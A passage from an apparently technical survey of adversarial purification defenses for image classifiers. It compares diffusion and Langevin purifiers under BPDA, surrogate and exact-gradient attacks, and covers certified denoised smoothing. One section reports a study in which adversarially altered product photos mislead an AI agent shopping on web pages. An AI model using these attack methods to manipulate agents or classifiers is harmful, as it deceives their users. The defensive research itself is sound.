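The result also weakens the argument from chaos, because a long, noisy chain resisted BPDA about as well as the original but did not resist exact gradients. However, Hill and colleagues made that argument only about BPDA, and nobody has reported whether the smooth network's sampler is chaotic.

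We expect the original network to be similarly vulnerable, because the two networks have the same layers, similar clean accuracy, and accuracies of 55.1% and 53.5% under the same adaptive BPDA attack. This doesn't prove it, since two networks that perform equally well against a weak attack can differ under a strong one. They were trained separately, so their low-energy regions may lie in different places. The smooth activation made the sampler's gradient easier to compute, but it might also have made the sampler itself easier to manipulate. Du and colleagues leave defenses with non-smooth activations to future work.

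### The missing test

The simplest test would be to use the original network to clean the 510 adversarial images made against the smooth one. At 27 seconds per image, this would take less than four hours. Accuracy well below 53.5% would prove that the original defense is weaker than it appeared under BPDA, regardless of how the attacker found the images. High accuracy would be inconclusive, because adversarial images made for one purifier often fail against another.

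A stronger test would run the original sampler forward and use a smooth substitute only in the backward pass. The attacker would store the original chain's images and noise, then compute each step's second derivatives with Leaky ReLU replaced by SoftLeakyReLU. This is BPDA with a better substitute than the identity. The attacker could reuse the original network's weights instead of training another network.

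Researchers have solved the same problem in attacks on saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a classifier's output. These maps are often gradients, so changing them requires second derivatives, which are zero in networks with ordinary ReLU activations. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, replaced ReLU with the smooth function

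softplus(x) = (1/β)·log(1 + exp(βx))

while searching for a perturbation, then tested the finished images on the original ReLU network. They could make a photograph of a dog produce the saliency map of a cat while leaving the classifier's output almost unchanged. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) also used softplus only to compute the gradient and found that the resulting images worked against the original network. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) smoothed ReLU's gradient during backpropagation for the same reason.

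A proof by Dombrowski and colleagues also gives a reason to expect a smooth substitute to work on a noisy sampler. It shows that, for a one-layer network, averaging the ReLU gradient over a suitable kind of random noise yields exactly the softplus gradient. The Langevin noise may smooth the corners of the original energy in a similar way, so that the average chain behaves as if the energy were smooth. The proof does not cover deeper networks, and the attacker would have to choose the amount of smoothing by experiment.

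Gradient-free attacks such as SPSA could avoid the activation problem, but they would be very slow. At the sampler speed Hill and colleagues report, an attack with 100 steps, 256 evaluations per step and 15 runs per evaluation would take about 14 hours per image. Du and colleagues don't report any of these tests on the original network, and no other group appears to have published one.

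## Score-based and diffusion purifiers

The long-run Langevin purifier needs 1,500 steps per image. Its network learns energies, and each step follows a gradient computed from them. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, trained a network to output the gradient directly, which let them clean images in far fewer steps.

### Adaptive Denoising Purification

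The score of an image x is ∇ₓ log p(x), the direction in which the image becomes more probable fastest. For an energy-based model it equals −∇U(x). To learn it, Yoon and colleagues add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a photograph x, which gives a noisy image x̃, and train a network s to minimize

‖x̃ + σ²·s(x̃) − x‖²

The network learns which way to move a noisy image to recover the photograph, and so approximates the score of noisy images. MALADE used the same relation at a single small noise level, whereas Yoon and colleagues train one network on many levels.

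Their purifier, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the input, on a color scale from 0 to 1.
2. Repeat xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖ·s(xₖ), without any new noise, until the score is close to zero or the steps run out.
3. Do this ten times and average the classifier's probabilities.

The noise is eight times the usual perturbation budget per color value. It covers the perturbation and turns the input into the kind of noisy image the network was trained on. To choose αₖ, the purifier takes a tiny trial step and measures how much the score shrinks, which indicates the distance to the nearest probability peak. It then moves about 5% of the way there.

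Without the noise in step 1, ADP had 90.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.9% under identity BPDA at 8/255. But SPSA, which uses only the system's outputs, reduced accuracy to 47.6%. When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, it is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. With the noise, clean accuracy was 86.1%, and accuracy was 69.7% under 100 steps of BPDA+EOT and 80.8% under SPSA. Yoon and colleagues took this to mean that the noise had fixed the weakness. But the noise may also have weakened SPSA, which has to estimate gradients from outputs that now vary from run to run.

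### DiffPure

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns photographs into noise. Time runs from 0 to 1, and at time t a photograph x has become

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · z

where z is Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 to nearly 0. A network learns the score of the noisy images at every t. The reverse process uses these scores to remove the noise in small steps, with a little fresh noise at each one. If it starts from pure noise, it generates a new picture.

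Nie and colleagues' DiffPure adds noise to the input image up to a diffusion time t*, then runs the diffusion process backward from t* to 0. They set t* to 0.1 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet.

Diffusion purification differs from Langevin sampling mainly in using a score that always matches the amount of noise still in the image. When Nie and colleagues kept the same network but ran Langevin sampling with only its score for clean images, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 38.5%.

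### Choosing t*

Nie and colleagues proved two results about t*. The first compares the distribution of clean images with that of adversarial images as both pass through the noising process. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them can only shrink, so more noise makes the two harder to tell apart. The second limits how far the cleaned image can end up from the original x. With high probability,

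‖T(x + δ) − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁·√(1/α(t*) − 1) + C₂·log(1/α(t*))

where C₁ depends on the number of color values and C₂ on the largest score. Both added terms grow with t*, so more noise also makes it easier to lose the class.

Neither result determines which t* to use. At t* = 0.1, α is about 0.90, and the bound's middle term alone is about 13, with color values scaled from 0 to 1. The typical distance between two CIFAR-10 images is about 14, based on the figure Yoon and colleagues used to set their noise. The bound therefore doesn't rule out the purifier returning a completely different image.

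The noise at t* = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.17 per color value on that scale, more than five times the attack budget of 0.031, so it masks the perturbation in each pixel. But along the perturbation's direction, as with Langevin noise, the noise is much weaker than the perturbation, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 against a shift of 1.74. Matching that shift would require a t* of about 0.5, which would leave little of the picture. At practical settings, the denoiser therefore has to remove most of the perturbation.

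Nie and colleagues chose t* by experiment. As t* grew, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. The best t* was larger for larger perturbations.

### The reported results

With t* = 0.1 and an ordinary Wide ResNet classifier, DiffPure had 89.0% clean and 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, measured on 512 images. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture, without extra data, had 65.2% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure had 67.8% clean and 40.9% robust accuracy, compared with 64.0% and 37.9% for adversarial training.

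DiffPure also protected against several kinds of attack. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, it kept 70.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, 70.9% against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1, and 55.0% against small spatial distortions. A network adversarially trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%, respectively.

Nie and colleagues computed the gradient with the adjoint method, because storing every denoising step took too much memory. The method treats the reverse process as a continuous equation and solves a second equation that carries the gradient from the cleaned image back to the noisy one. It recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them. The gradient is exact in theory, but a computer takes steps of finite size, so the recomputed images can drift away from those the purifier produced.

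In one of their experiments, a version with a deterministic reverse process had 90.8% accuracy on clean images but only 39.9% under attack. They suggested that randomness makes a purifier more robust, but it could equally have weakened the attack used to test it.

### Attacks through a shorter denoising process

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation through a surrogate, a version of the purifier that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes gradients through about five of these steps, then tests the finished image on the full purifier.

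Using surrogate gradients is BPDA with a much better substitute than the identity. PGD with averaging over 20 runs left DiffPure with 74.4% accuracy when it used adjoint gradients and 46.8% when it used surrogate gradients. AutoAttack was weaker, leaving DiffPure with 63.6% with surrogate gradients. It isn't well suited to defenses that give random outputs. ADP's accuracy fell from 66.9% under BPDA to 33.5% under an attack with gradients through the purifier.

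Lee and Kim were adapting advice from Croce and colleagues, who in 2022 examined defenses that do extra computation on each input. Croce and colleagues stressed searching for worst-case perturbations, because randomness and repeated network calls obfuscate gradients in such defenses. For example, SODEF, a defense of this type that doesn't use diffusion, had 57.8% accuracy against attacks using adjoint gradients but only 49.3% against attacks using direct ones, which is below the 53.7% of the undefended classifier.

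Their results for GDMP show how a weak attack can also mislead designers. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that pulls the image back toward the input at every denoising step. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent at 8/255 for two ways of measuring closeness to the input.

| Pull toward the input | Clean | BPDA | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| Squared error | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
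| Structural similarity | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

Pulling the purified image toward the input preserves the adversarial perturbation as well as the image content. The surrogate attack shows this, but under BPDA the pull appears to improve clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

Randomness also helps much less under the better attack. With five denoising steps and t* = 0.1, Lee and Kim measured 44.8% for a random reverse process and 37.2% for a deterministic one. At t* = 0.2, the deterministic process was slightly ahead. Most of the 31-point gap that Nie and colleagues had found was probably due to the attack they used.

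Lee and Kim then built a purifier that noises and denoises an image eight times, using less noise at first and more at the end. It had 90.2% clean accuracy and 55.8% robust accuracy. The robust figure is less certain than it looks, because when they tested repeated purification, attacks through only two of the three rounds worked better than attacks through all three. *Keep It Real* later found the same pattern with image codecs, where obfuscated gradients caused it.

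### DiffAttack and DiffBreak

DiffAttack, by Kang, Song and Li (2023), saves memory by recomputing the denoising process one segment at a time. It also adds a loss term that pushes the intermediate images away from a good reconstruction. It reported 46.9% accuracy for DiffPure under this attack, about the same as under the surrogate attack.

Du and colleagues re-tested adversarial images from DiffAttack's pipeline and found 55.5% accuracy with one purification run per image and 61.6% with 50 runs. The original figure probably includes images that fool the purifier only by chance, so 61.6% is the relevant figure for a defender who averages many runs.

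DiffBreak, by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), lets the defender classify an image by majority vote over several cleaned copies. Its attack limits a learned measure of perceptual distance instead of the change to each pixel, so its results should not be compared directly with those for a per-pixel limit of 8/255. Wang and colleagues compared it with their own attack at equal perceptual distance. They made adversarial images with each attack against one fast diffusion purifier, then tested them on DiffPure. The success rate was 53.0% for DiffBreak and 63.6% for their attack.

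### Exact gradients

MEFA, the checkpointing attack that reduced the smooth Langevin purifier's accuracy to 6.1%, also works on diffusion purifiers. The next table lists DiffPure's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under each gradient discussed so far. All the attacks average over 20 runs. The first row and the last two come from Du and colleagues, who average the classifier's outputs over 50 runs.

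| Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (BPDA) | PGD | 86.1 |
| Adjoint | PGD | 74.4 |
| Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.6 |
| Five-step surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.6 |
| Five-step surrogate | PGD | 46.8 |
| Exact | PGD, adaptive steps | 42.8 |
| Exact | PGD, fixed steps | 41.8 |

The surrogate had revealed most of the weakness on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet. Lee and Kim's attack left a ResNet-50 protected by DiffPure with 38.7% accuracy, close to the original 40.9%, while exact gradients reduced it to 22%. A larger classifier, WideResNet-50-2, fell from 44.4% to 34%. Du and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet images, so the error is about 4 points. Their images were also easier than average, since 90% were classified correctly without a purifier, so the drop to 22% may understate the damage.

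DiffPure still keeps far more accuracy than the smooth Langevin purifier did under the same kind of attack. The gradient is correct to within rounding error, and two ways of choosing the step size give accuracies within a point of each other. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure kept 77.7% accuracy when attacked with exact gradients, just below the 78.6% that Nie and colleagues had reported.

Du and colleagues also attacked a purifier based on a discrete-time diffusion model, which kept 35.5% accuracy under attack at 8/255. When they trained the diffusion model on photographs of food instead of CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy was still 82.8%, but accuracy under attack was 7.7%. A model can therefore preserve the class of unfamiliar images but fail to remove perturbations from them. Training on CINIC-10, a larger set that combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet images, gave 37.9% accuracy under attack.

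### Why the identity is a poor substitute

Accuracy is 86.1% under BPDA, more than twice the 41.8% under exact gradients. Wang and colleagues attribute BPDA's failure to the structured changes that diffusion purifiers make even to clean images, which violate its assumption that T(x) ≈ x.

They also added random noise of ±16/255 to images and recorded how each value in the cleaned output changed. With diffusion purifiers, many values shifted in the same direction whichever sign the noise had. The purifier hadn't restored the original values in those cases, but the attacker couldn't control the direction of the shift either. Identity BPDA, by contrast, assumes that every change to the input produces an equal change in the output.

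An idealized denoiser shows how much this matters. Suppose natural images follow a bell curve with variance v along some direction. The best estimate of the clean image then multiplies any change along that direction by

v / (v + σ²)

where σ is the noise level. With σ = 0.17, a change along a direction in which images vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1, keeps 97% of its size. A change along a direction in which they hardly vary, with a standard deviation of 0.01, keeps 0.3%. The exact gradient favors the first direction by a factor of nearly 300, while BPDA treats both alike, just as it did with the Langevin sampler. The multipliers are never negative, so BPDA still makes some progress. This fits its small effect on DiffPure, from 93.7% to 86.1%.

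### A noise level for each image

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every image, attacked or not. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture of a dog that the classifier labels a frog at t* = 0.1 but a dog at 0.06. Other images need more noise than the standard amount.

The SSNI method sets the noise level from the length of the score vector, ‖s(x)‖. This length is small for typical photographs and grows with the size of the perturbation, so cleaner images get less noise. Sun and colleagues report that adding SSNI to existing diffusion purifiers raised both clean and robust accuracy, including under an adaptive white-box attack.

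But an attacker can partly control the score. A perturbation that keeps ‖s(x)‖ small would get less noise, much as an adversarial image with high likelihood evaded PixelCNN. Later tests suggest that SSNI often adds too little noise. In the transfer experiment by Wang and colleagues, SSNI preserved 97.8% of clean labels, more than any other purifier, but their attack succeeded against it 91.2% of the time, compared with 58% to 81% for the other four diffusion purifiers. Identity BPDA succeeded 64.0% of the time against SSNI and 15.8% against DiffPure, as we would expect if SSNI stays closer to the identity function.

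### Web pages read by an AI agent

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested SSNI and other purifiers by using them to clean images before they reach an AI agent that reads a web-shop page and picks one of five products. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per color value, eight times the usual limit. The change is visible, but people can still recognize the product.

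SSNI's estimate failed on smooth, low-frequency perturbations, where the noise level it set for the altered photo rose by only about 1%. Against attackers who didn't know about the purifier, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%.

The strongest results came from Divide-and-Conquer, a diffusion purifier that adds more noise where an attention map marks the important parts of the image. A four-step version kept accuracy at 87.5% against attackers who didn't know about it and 57.5% against an adaptive attack through the denoiser, and lost 3 points on clean pages. The attention map did not measurably help. With more noise outside the marked region, accuracy was 80.8% under the adaptive attack and fell by 5.3 points on clean pages.

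These adaptive figures are loose upper bounds. The attack ran on 60 pages for 60 iterations and averaged only two noise draws per iteration, compared with 20 in the attacks on DiffPure above.

The study also found a practical problem with diffusion models built for small images. Shrinking the input to 256 × 256 pixels, as Divide-and-Conquer normally does, reduced clean accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points. Running the purifier on overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced it by 4.0 points.

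### PurSAMERE and the case for a deterministic purifier

*PurSAMERE* (February 2026) removes the randomness from purification. The paper cites tests by Liu and colleagues in which the attacker knew the random numbers that a diffusion purifier would draw. Accuracy fell from 85.9% on clean images to 16.8%, or to 5.0% with a faster sampler. A defender who draws new numbers for each image doesn't face that attacker, but the result shows that any single denoising path is easy to attack.

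PurSAMERE searches near the input for an image that minimizes

R(x) = E‖z + σ·s(x + σz)‖²

where z is Gaussian noise. In words, it adds noise to a candidate image, lets the score network remove it, and measures the error that remains. For small σ,

R(x) ≈ d + σ²·( ‖s(x)‖² + 2·tr ∇s(x) )

where d is the number of color values. The first term in the brackets is zero wherever the score vanishes, which includes saddle points, so ADP's steps can get stuck there. The second adds up the curvature of log p in every direction, and it's negative at a peak. Minimizing R therefore favors peaks. To avoid false minima caused by errors in the network, the search looks for a point where R stays low even after the worst small shift. It uses a fixed set of noise samples, so the same input always gives the same output.

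Letting the search move the image further lowered clean accuracy but raised accuracy under attack. With Euclidean limits of 2, 2.5 and 3 on this movement, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.2%, 88.5% and 85.7%, and accuracy under 20 steps of identity BPDA was 48.2%, 63.4% and 69.1%. With a limit of 3, accuracy under 200 steps of the same attack was 67.9% on 1,000 images.

The trend may arise because a wider search removes more of the perturbation, or because it moves the image so far that the identity is no longer a useful substitute for the purifier's Jacobian. BPDA results can't distinguish between these explanations. The smooth Langevin purifier had 49.8% accuracy under BPDA but only 6.1% under an attack with exact gradients. PurSAMERE is deterministic, so attacking it doesn't require EOT, but an attack that ignores the Jacobian of its 232-step search can still fail. The paper reports no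 attack with exact gradients.

Its comparison with other purifiers is probably unfair for the same reason. It lists DiffPure at 42.2% under an attack it labels BPDA+EOT. That is close to Du and colleagues' 41.8% with exact gradients and far from their 86.1% with BPDA, so the figure most likely comes from an attack that backpropagates through the denoiser.

### Purifiers trained on adversarial examples

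Most purifiers learn only from normal images. ADBM and ADDT, both from 2025, train the diffusion model on adversarial examples as well, so that it learns to remove perturbations along with Gaussian noise. The designer then again has to choose which attacks to train on, and avoiding that choice was part of the original appeal of purifiers.

*PurSAMERE* quotes figures for ADBM of 91.9% accuracy on clean images and 47.7% under attack at 8/255, about 5 points above DiffPure in the same test. ADDT helped a fast deterministic sampler most. When the attacker knew all the random numbers, ADDT raised that sampler's accuracy from 5.0% to 39.2%, but raised the usual random sampler's accuracy only from 16.8% to 17.1%.

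### Comparison with adversarial training

The table compares CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent at 8/255. The first row is the top entry in Bunzel's 2026 study of RobustBench, and the second is a network with the same architecture as the classifiers used with the purifiers.

| Defense | Gradient used in the attack | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, best on RobustBench | Exact | 93.6 | 75.3 |
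| Adversarial training, WideResNet-28-10 | Exact | 87.5 | 63.4 |
| PurSAMERE | Identity | 84.6 | 67.9 |
| Eight-round diffusion purifier | Surrogate | 90.2 | 55.8 |
| ADBM | Probably through the purifier | 91.9 | 47.7 |
| DiffPure | Exact | 93.3 | 41.8 |
| ADP | Through the purifier | 85.7 | 33.5 |

The best adversarially trained model beats DiffPure by more than 33 points in robust accuracy and has about the same clean accuracy. It also classifies an image in one pass, while DiffPure has to run a diffusion model first, and DiffPure's clean accuracy here relies on 50 runs. PurSAMERE is the only purifier within 10 points of the best adversarially trained model, but it was tested against the weakest attack.

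Purifiers do better than adversarially trained networks against types of attack those networks weren't trained on. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, DiffPure kept 60.8% accuracy and ADBM 63.3%, in figures that PurSAMERE quotes. The ℓ∞-trained network that Nie and colleagues tested kept 19.2%. That network was small and is now old, so a current one might do better.

Using adjoint gradients, Nie and colleagues found that an adversarially trained classifier with DiffPure in front of it was more robust than either defense alone. Lee and Kim later found the opposite using surrogate gradients. One adversarially trained classifier had 69.0% accuracy alone, 58.2% behind a diffusion purifier with t* = 0.1, and 53.0% with t* = 0.2. Adversarial training had made the classifier robust to changes of up to 8/255, but the purifier made larger ones.

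## Cleaning with a mathematical guarantee: denoised smoothing

All the robust accuracies in that comparison are upper bounds, but denoised smoothing, a form of purification, gives a lower bound. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans and classifies each copy, and takes the most common label. If that label has a large enough majority, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain length can change it.

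### Randomized smoothing

The theorem belongs to randomized smoothing, a method that works with or without a purifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + ε) = c )

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every color value. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g gives x + δ the same label as x for every perturbation δ whose Euclidean length is below

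R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 · 2.56, or about 0.64.

To see why, picture the noisy copies of x as a cloud centered on x. A perturbation moves the whole cloud by δ without changing its shape. In the example, we know only that 90% of the original cloud gets label A. The worst case for the defender is that the other 10% lies as far as possible in the direction of δ, because the moved cloud covers that region most heavily. The boundary between the two labels is then a flat surface at right angles to δ, at a distance of 1.28σ = 0.64 from x. After the move, the share of the cloud with label A is

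Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With this arrangement of the labels, A's share is 61% for a perturbation of length 0.5 and 50% for one of length 0.64. No other arrangement gives A a smaller share. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without more information about f, because for any perturbation longer than the radius it gives, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B would change its label.

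### Counting votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class.
2. Classify a larger set of new copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use one minus this limit for p_B.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

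If 9,000 of 10,000 copies get the winning label, the lower limit is about 0.89, and the certified radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.61. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that get the correct label and a certified radius of at least r.

Obfuscated gradients can't inflate certified accuracy, because the certification procedure doesn't use attacks or gradients. It only counts the labels the classifier gives to noisy copies of unmodified test images, so certified accuracy goes up only if more of those copies get the right label.

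### Why the guarantee covers any purifier

The theorem holds for every function f, deterministic or random, so it also holds for f(T(x + ε)) with any purifier T. The attacker can only move the cloud of noisy images, and no later processing can make two overlapping clouds easier to tell apart. A bad purifier therefore lowers certified accuracy without making any certificate false. With the earlier purifier that turns every picture into the same grey square, all the votes go to one class and the certificate is true, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%.

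Averaging over many Langevin runs resembles denoised smoothing but provides no certificate. Its robustness also depends on how much two distributions overlap. The formula above gives the overlap for Gaussian noise, but nobody can calculate it for a 1,500-step Langevin sampler. The theorem would also cover a majority vote over runs of DiffPure, which begins by adding Gaussian noise, but DiffPure's published accuracies were measured under attack and are not certified.

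The guarantee does require that the purifier receive only the noisy copy. A purifier like GDMP, which pulls the image back toward the input at every step, uses the input many times and needs its own proof. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, give one by treating each use as a separate noisy measurement. Measurements with noise levels σᵢ count together as one measurement at level σ, where

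1/σ² = Σᵢ 1/σᵢ²

For example, two measurements at noise level 0.71 give the same guarantee as one at 0.5. The purifier stops using the input when its measurements reach the total that the guarantee allows.

### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which makes p_A small, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%, compared with 52% for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images.

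Salman and colleagues' denoiser has an easier task than the purifiers described so far. It only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, whose distribution is known exactly, and not the adversarial perturbation. It also doesn't have to restore the picture. Denoisers trained to preserve the classifier's label left strange artifacts in the images, but more images could be certified with them than with denoisers trained to reproduce the original pixels. Salman and colleagues also put their denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services, without access to the models, and obtained certificates for some of the images.

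Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still describes as the typical choice. They find the diffusion time t at which

(1 − α(t)) / α(t) = σ²

with both models on the same color scale. They then multiply the noisy image by √α(t), run the network once to estimate the clean image, and classify the result. Training on many noise levels seems to be what makes diffusion models good at this. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a classifier labeled 72.3% of images correctly after a standard diffusion model had denoised them, but 60.1% after a model trained only on that noise level.

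The next table lists certified accuracy in percent at several ℓ2 radii. Each row uses the best σ for each radius, so one row can combine results from several classifiers. The last two rows are from 2025.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 43 | 22 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
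| Custom denoiser (Salman and colleagues) | 41 | 19 | 33 | 14 | – |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.0 | 32.1 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 |
| Denoising and classifying in one network | 61.4 | 39.2 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on hard cases | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 | 40 |

The last row comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They point out that one-step denoising returns

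x + σ · (added noise − estimated noise)

so every error in the estimate stays in the image, and the classifier has never trained on such images. They search for the noise that leads to the most confusing denoised images, much as PGD searches for perturbations, and train the classifier on the results. Their ImageNet figures rest on only 100 images, so each has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. But their method beat training on random denoised images at all six radii they tested.

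The single network in the row above it comes from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025). When both methods used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and classifiers of equal size, this network certified 27.0% of ImageNet images at radius 2.0, compared with 21.2% for a diffusion denoiser. It took 6 seconds per image, while the diffusion denoiser took almost 4 minutes.

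Both 2025 methods train the classifier, so they lose one of the main advantages of purification, which is that the classifier can be left unmodified. Among methods that keep this advantage, the 2022 results remain strong. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) still reports better ImageNet results for them than for its own method, though its method is 9 to 12 times faster than purifying with a diffusion model.

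### One denoising step or many

Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better on images denoised in a single step than on images denoised in a diffusion model's usual series of small steps, even though the single-step images are blurrier. Each further step adds fresh noise that destroys information about the original, and the model replaces it with generated details. These details can change what the image shows, for example from a dog to a cat. A single step gives roughly the average of the images that the full process could generate, according to an analysis in *DiffSmooth* (2023).

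Lei and colleagues compared one denoising step with DensePure, a purifier that takes several steps and can vote over several denoising runs for each noisy copy. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

| Denoising | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 61.0 | 41.4 | 4 minutes |
| Several steps, one run | 57.0 | 38.0 | 17 minutes |
| Several steps, five runs | 64.6 | 38.4 | 52 minutes |

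Extra denoising steps help more when the noise is heavy. Shpilevskiy and colleagues measured the share of ImageNet images that got the correct label with any certified radius. At σ = 1.0, one-step denoising scored 62.0% and DensePure with five runs scored 61.6%. At σ = 1.5, one-step denoising scored 38.4%, DensePure 45.6%, and their own purifier 46.8% with five runs. Voting over runs raises the winning label's share on easy images, but it can strengthen a wrong label on hard ones. At σ = 1.5, voting lowered DensePure's clean accuracy from 58.0% to 55.2%.

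Denoising in many steps seems to hurt accuracy because of the noise added between steps, not because of the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues tried a sampler that adds no noise between its 18 steps. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a Wide ResNet then labeled 73.0% of images correctly, compared with 64.0% after one step. A larger classifier gained only 1.5 points. They didn't report certified accuracy for this sampler, which runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy. One step is still the sensible default at low noise, mainly because certification repeats the denoising thousands of times.

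### Clean accuracy and the choice of noise

The noise level σ limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies vote for the same class, the procedure can certify a radius of no more than about 3.8σ, or 3.2σ with 10,000 copies. A larger σ raises this limit, but the added noise hides more of the image. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is 97.9% accurate by itself. With smoothing, its accuracy fell to 88.1% at σ = 0.25, 77.0% at 0.5 and 49.5% at 1.0.

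*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each image. SSNI also chose its noise per image, but an attacker could influence that choice. Here a smoothed network picks σ from three values and certifies that its choice stays the same within some radius. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image using that σ, and the final radius is the smaller of their two radii. On CIFAR-10 this gave 70.5% accuracy without an attack and 8.8% at radius 1.75. With a fixed σ of 1.0 and no extra training of the classifier, the figures were 48.0% and 7.3%.

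### Samples and abstentions

*RRISE* (2026) calculates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies each would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, and trains a network to predict the vote instead. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) has run a faster certification method on a Raspberry Pi.

A defender who needs only a label can use far fewer copies, but the classifier then abstains more often. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also force abstentions with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, where the vote may be almost even.

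With 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering the chance of a false certificate from 0.1% to one in a million reduces the largest certified radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. *LipNeXt* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it objects that 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses and that reducing it takes many more samples. Certificates with no chance of being false do exist, and *LipNeXt* develops one kind, but they require a specially designed classifier.

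### How far the guarantee reaches

The certified radii are small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within that budget can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, and the dual method certifies only 8.8% of images at about that radius. A certificate at radius 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 2.3/255. The gap is wider on ImageNet, where the 8/255 budget allows an ℓ2 norm of about 12, four times the largest radius that Carlini and colleagues tested.

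The 8.8% isn't directly comparable with the accuracies that adversarially trained networks keep under attack, because it is a lower bound and the smoothed classifier may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. It is still slightly higher than the 6.1% that the smooth Langevin purifier kept under attack with exact gradients.

Guarantees are more useful at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at that budget after training the classifier further on denoised images, while DiffPure classified 77.7% correctly under the strongest attack so far.
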